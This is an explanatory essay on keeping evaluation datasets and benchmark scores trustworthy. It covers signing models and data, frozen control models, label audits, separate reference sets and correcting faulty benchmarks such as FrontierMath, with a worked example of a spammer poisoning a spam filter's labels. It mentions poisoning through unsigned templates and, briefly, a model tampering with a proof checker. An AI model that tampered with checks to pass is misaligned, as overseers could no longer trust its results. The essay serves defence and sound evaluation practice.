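The chain of hashes makes the record hard to rewrite. If someone alters entry 10, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 11, so they have to rewrite entry 11 and every entry after it. A person who controls the whole record could still do that, so the company can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every week. A rewritten record would not match the auditor's copy.

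The fourth step follows the sheet's advice on training databases, which is to check the certificate at every training run and, if the check fails, to stop and audit the whole database. For datasets that are lists of web addresses, the sheet advises users to check each file's hash when they download it and discard any that fail. This would defeat an attacker who buys expired domains but also discard much harmless data. Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions pictures that Carlini's team found still online, about 1.8 million (62%) would have failed because they were no longer identical to the originals.

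Signing only some of the files leaves the others open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks through the templates and settings around a model, which publishers often leave unsigned even when they sign the model's parameters. Signing the whole bundle and checking it at run time would prevent these attacks, but the paper reports that publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do so. If the email company signed its messages and labels but not its settings, an employee could raise the score by changing the filter's cut-off from 0.5.

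The company cannot hash a rented language model that it uses as a grader, because it never sees the model file. It can sign the grader's instructions and stored explanations that staff have marked by hand, and have the grader mark those explanations again each week. If its marks change, the grader has probably changed.

A valid signature does not make the data correct. If 40 labels were wrong when the company signed the answer key, all 40 will still be wrong when the signature is verified. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, explains that a model's signature establishes who published the model and that nobody has altered it since, but does not guarantee that it performs well. The paper advises producers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between training and publication. It also advises users to verify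 the signature as close as possible to the moment of use. The email company should therefore sign the answer key on the day staff finish it, and give the private key to someone who does not work on the filter.

The email company should also test the protection itself. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) describes a benchmark for coding agents that will not start a run unless a set of security probes has passed, and its results carry the hash of the approved script. Even so, Hickey found that one of his grading programs had been running outside a sealed-off environment, although its description said it ran in one. The company could change one label in a copy of its answer key and confirm that Monday's test does not start.

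### Current practice in signing

The tools for signing models are fairly mature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format in which one signature covers a list of file hashes, including those of settings files and datasets if needed. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* distinguishes the signature from the checksum that its software runs automatically after a download. The checksum detects a damaged or altered file, while the signature also identifies the publisher.

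Long-lived private keys can leak, so many projects use Sigstore, a free service that issues short-lived signing certificates tied to a person's or organisation's identity. Sigstore enters each signature in a public append-only log, according to the package page for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software that implements the format. Anyone who checks a model can confirm that its signature is in the log, and a publisher can watch the log for signatures that others have made in its name.

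Signing datasets is less developed than signing models. CoSAI concentrates on models and says the same approach can extend to datasets once the software is in place. *Sentry* (2025) presents a research system that authenticates both. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that link a model's hash to the versions of the data, code and settings that produced it, and CoSAI suggests similar statements about test scores. The email company could sign a statement that its filter scored 97% on the reference dataset, identifying both by their hashes. Nobody could then present the score as another filter's, but the score would still be wrong if the dataset's labels were wrong.

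*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) argues that an operator needs signatures even if it downloads everything from a well-protected site, because the site's security does not carry over to mirrors, company proxies and copies that others have uploaded elsewhere. A signature stays with the file, so the operator can check it wherever the copy came from.

But the signed file is often not the one people run. Many users download compressed versions of open models, usually made by someone other than the developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face. None included enough information about how the files were made for an outsider to rebuild them exactly and confirm that they came from the original model. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone tampered with them. When the researchers supplied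 two settings missing from the descriptions, they rebuilt seven of eight files from four collections, bit for bit. Whoever compressed a model could sign the result, but the signature would only identify the signer, who could just as easily sign a version with a backdoor. An operator that wants to keep a model for later comparisons should therefore store and sign the exact file it runs, because it may be unable to recreate that file.

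### Reading the frozen control model

The frozen control model can reveal changes in the test setup that the hashes don't cover, such as new processors or an updated grader. Each Monday, the company runs the control and the current filter on the same messages and compares both results with earlier ones.

| Control | Current filter | What it implies | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | These messages reveal no change in the filter or the test | Use other tests for backdoors and new kinds of mail |
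| Steady | Moved | The filter has changed | Examine the last retraining |
| Moved | Moved | The test or the machinery has changed, and perhaps the filter too | Compare the sizes of the two changes |
| Moved | Steady | The test has changed, and a change in the filter has offset the effect | Read the messages on which the control's result changed |

The company should compare the control's verdicts message by message. For a spam filter, even one difference means the test or the machinery has changed. For a language model, the company should allow for some differences, because rounding alone can change some results.

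Suppose the company updates the program that strips formatting, and the control then falls from 97.0% to 95.5% while the current filter falls from 97.0% to 94.5%. The update probably accounts for 1.5 points of the current filter's fall and the retraining for the other point. This assumes that the update lowers both results equally.

That assumption fails badly in the case of the pill advertisements. If the false labels and the poisoned training arrive in the same week, the current filter's score rises by 0.2 points, but a clean control's score falls by 4.6 points because it still blocks the advertisements. Subtracting one change from the other would make the poisoned filter appear to have improved by 4.8 points. Reading the 48 messages that the control newly got "wrong" would make the cause obvious, because all of them were advertisements for pills.

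A control cannot reveal a fault that was there when the company first ran it. If staff mislabelled 40 messages at the start, those mistakes affect all of the control's scores equally, so the score stays at 97%. The control also cannot reveal poisoning that predates the copy, or labels that have gone out of date.

A customer who rents a language model cannot keep it from changing. They can run a small open model on their own machines as a control, to check whether their prompts, scoring program or grader have changed, but this does not test the provider's servers.

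### Auditing the labels

To find old mistakes, the company has to label some of the messages again. It should draw them at random and give them to people who can't see the recorded labels or the filter's output, since either could influence their judgement. Two people label each message independently, and a third settles any disagreement.

Suppose the reference dataset has grown to 10,000 messages and the auditors find no errors in a random 300. If a share p of the labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be

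(1 − p)^300

At p = 1%, this is 4.9%, so the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its labels are wrong. The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three. If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

One percent of 10,000 is still 100 labels, and an attacker may need far fewer. Suppose he has changed ten. Each has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the auditors miss all ten is

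(1 − 0.03)^10 ≈ 74%

The audit would pass about three times in four. The auditors would need to label about 2,600 messages, more than a quarter of the dataset, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten.

Ten false labels can move overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so the attacker would gain little by scattering them. He could gain more by placing them all among the 400 bank notices, where they could hide a 2.5-point fall in accuracy. A random sample of 300 messages contains only about 12 bank notices. If the auditors instead check 200 bank notices and 100 other messages, they will miss all ten false labels less than once in 1,000 audits. This weakens the guarantee for the rest of the dataset, because finding no errors in 100 messages limits the error rate there only to about 3%.

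When the company samples one group more heavily, it has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the dataset. If 10 of the 200 bank notices and 1 of the 100 other messages had wrong labels, the sample's raw error rate would be 3.7%. But bank notices make up only 4% of the dataset, so the estimated error rate for the whole dataset would be 0.04 × 5% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 1.2%.

Auditors can also usefully check the messages on which two versions of the filter disagree. Only false labels on those messages can reverse the comparison, and relabelling all 80 in the earlier example takes less work than a general audit of 300. Auditors need to check both the 50 messages that only the old filter got right and the 30 that only the new filter got right. If they checked only the 50, they would correct labelling mistakes that counted against the new filter and leave those that counted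 in its favour.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they notice only 80% of wrong labels, finding none in 300 messages puts the limit at 1.25% instead of 1%. The company can estimate how many they miss by planting wrong labels in a practice batch. Hickey checked his automatic graders in a similar way, by writing 44 defective programs, and his hidden tests rejected them all. But he wrote both the tests and the defects, so he treats this figure as a ceiling. The email company's planted mistakes might likewise be easier to spot than a spammer's.

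Auditing a random sample is a better way to find errors than waiting for people to report them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. In a later review, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems. If reviewers had checked 30 random problems as thoroughly at the time of the estimate, they would probably have found about a dozen faulty ones.

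### A second reference of separate origin

Even a careful audit can miss a few planted errors, so the company has good reason to keep a second reference dataset, separate enough that a single attack or mistake is unlikely to affect both. Its messages should come from a different source, such as mailboxes set up only to attract spam and mail donated by volunteers. Different people should label them, perhaps at an outside firm, and the company should store them on a separate system under a different private key.

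Suppose this second dataset also has 1,000 messages, 50 of them pill advertisements with correct labels. The poisoned retraining appears to raise accuracy by 4.8 points on the compromised dataset, but lowers it by 4.8 points on the second. The two changes would usually differ by about one point by chance, but here they differ by 9.6. The company can't tell from the numbers alone which dataset is wrong, but it should not approve the filter until someone has read the 48 disputed messages in each.

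This protection works only if the datasets are separate. If the company labelled both from user reports, the same spammer could corrupt both, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. A second dataset also roughly doubles the cost of labelling. A company that can't afford this could make the second set small and fill it with messages that someone would profit from having misclassified.

### Private, renewed and constructed test sets

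Most of FrontierMath is private, to keep models from training on the answers. The current version has 338 problems, and 12 of them are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and has the problems and solutions for all but 50 of those.

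A mathematician who suspects a mistake in FrontierMath can inspect fewer than 4% of the problems, which greatly limits outside scrutiny. By contrast, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) comes with its prompts, hidden tests, reference solutions, run records and a script that recalculates all 1,642 scores. Any reader can look for mistakes, but the tests are no longer hidden, and future models may train on them.

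There are compromises between these extremes. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test of whether detectors can recognise harmful add-ons for AI agents, publishes hashes and data assignments for its 9,740 items separately from the original packages, some of which have restrictive licences. The owner of a secret test could publish hashes before using it, and later prove to an auditor that the questions had not changed. The email company would have to combine each message with a secret random number before hashing it. Otherwise a spammer could hash his old messages and find out which were in the test.

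Testers can also guard against leaks by regularly replacing the items. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), by Naman Jain and colleagues, collects new problems from programming contests and records when each appeared, so that testers can use only problems published after a model's training data ends. One DeepSeek model scored markedly lower on problems published after its release, which suggests that it had trained on some of the earlier ones. The 200 live messages that the email company labels each week also provide a fresh test set, which can include new kinds of spam as they appear.

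Testing on new messages each time requires constant labelling and makes scores from different dates harder to compare. A filter that is right 90% of the time will typically score about 1.3 points apart on two random sets of 1,000 messages, just by chance. New messages may also be harder or easier than old ones. Running the frozen control on each new set helps because the company can track the gap between it and the current filter. But the control was trained on old mail and will probably get worse at sorting new mail, so the gap may widen even when the current filter has not improved.

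Some test items need no human labeller because the way they are made determines their answers. Narayanan and Kapoor knew that their numbers were composite because they had made each one by multiplying two primes. The email company could replace each link in genuine bank notices with one to an unrelated address. It would know that every altered notice was a forgery, and it could make new ones each week. However, criminals may forge notices differently, and the filter might learn to recognise the company's method instead of fraud. A mistake in the program that makes the forgeries could also spoil every item.

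In mathematics, a computer can check an answer that nobody knew in advance. Epoch AI's *AI in math* announces FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems released in September 2026 that were still unsolved that August. Epoch states them in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify each step of a proof. There is therefore no answer key that could leak or contain errors. But someone still has to translate each problem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof would not solve the original problem.

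A model might also tamper with the check. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of translating advanced mathematics into Lean, guards against this by building a fresh workspace from a trusted copy and inserting only the files that contain the model's answer. The checker then confirms that the model has not altered the statements it had to prove or added its own assumptions. This protection is strong but works only where a program can verify the answer, and a proof checker cannot decide, for example, whether a shop's weekly offers are spam.

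### Repairing a reference and its past results

When the company finds a fault, it should warn anyone who relies on the scores before finishing the repair. Epoch AI did this on 11 May 2026, when it announced that a review had flagged serious errors in FrontierMath and that corrected scores would follow. It released the corrected version a month later. The email company could also suspend any rule that uses the faulty dataset to accept or reject a filter automatically.

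The company must next find out when the false labels entered the answer key. If it has signed versions of the key, it can find the first week that contained those labels and treat every score since then as suspect. If not, it may be able to identify the week from the control model's stored results, which would have changed at the same time. If it has neither, it must treat every score since the last version it can show to be sound as suspect.

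Some old scores can be corrected without running any models again. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults found in January 2026. One was a faulty grader for a sound problem, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other was an error in a problem itself. The stored answers were useless because the models had answered a different question, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10%. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

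On a test with 48 private problems, each is worth about two points, so a model could gain up to four from two problems. Epoch's 10% cut-off saved money and probably made little difference, since weak models rarely solve such problems. But a model that had solved only one problem would double its score by solving another, so the lowest scores are less certain than the rest.

The email company can correct the pill case just by re-scoring, because it stored every verdict and only the labels were wrong. Using the corrected labels raises the clean filter's score by 4.6 points and lowers the poisoned filter's by 5 points. Staff should decide on the corrected labels without knowing which filter will benefit.

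These two filters also show why the company can't convert old scores with a single adjustment. Adding the clean filter's 4.6 points to the poisoned filter's score would give 99.9%, which is almost ten points too high. If the company replaces the dataset instead of just correcting the labels, it should test several stored filters, good and bad, on both the old and new datasets. It can then see how much of a difference in scores comes from the dataset and how much from the filters.

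Epoch AI did something similar when it released the second version of FrontierMath, keeping the first version online with the label "old". backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, shows that Epoch then published new scores for a selection of notable models. The scores rose, but Epoch reports that the rankings stayed similar. The old scores were therefore mostly reliable for deciding which model was better, but too low as a measure of how much mathematics the models could do.

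Part of such a rise can come from removing problems. The hardest tier went from 48 private problems to 41. A model that had solved 20 of the original 48, all of which were kept, would go from 42% to 49% without solving anything new. Anyone who compared its old score with another model's new score would mistake the effect of the removals for progress.

Changing a test's settings also invalidates comparisons with earlier scores. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem because more of them were reaching the limit. It gave the test a new version number and reran it on a selection of recent, high-performing models. Older models that it did not rerun have scores only under the tighter limit.

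Some results cannot be corrected, and the company should mark them rather than quietly delete them or leave them unchanged. Suppose it had kept only the poisoned filter's total of 953 correct verdicts and later learned that 50 labels were wrong. The true total could be anywhere from 903 to 997. Recording that range is more honest than keeping 95.3%, and it shows later readers that the result cannot settle a close comparison. Epoch similarly warns in its notes on Grok 4 that connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems in one test and that it generally counted such failures as wrong answers. The published score was 2%, but it would have been about 19% if Grok 4 had solved all eight.

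Finally, the company has to review the decisions it based on the faulty scores. It approved the poisoned filter, and its rule against any fall of more than two points may have blocked the clean one. It should restore the clean filter, remove the spammer's reports from the training data and retrain. It should then look for legitimate mail that the poisoned filter diverted, and correct any accuracy figures it gave to customers. If it also used the dataset to choose between two language model suppliers, it should repeat that comparison before renewing the contract.
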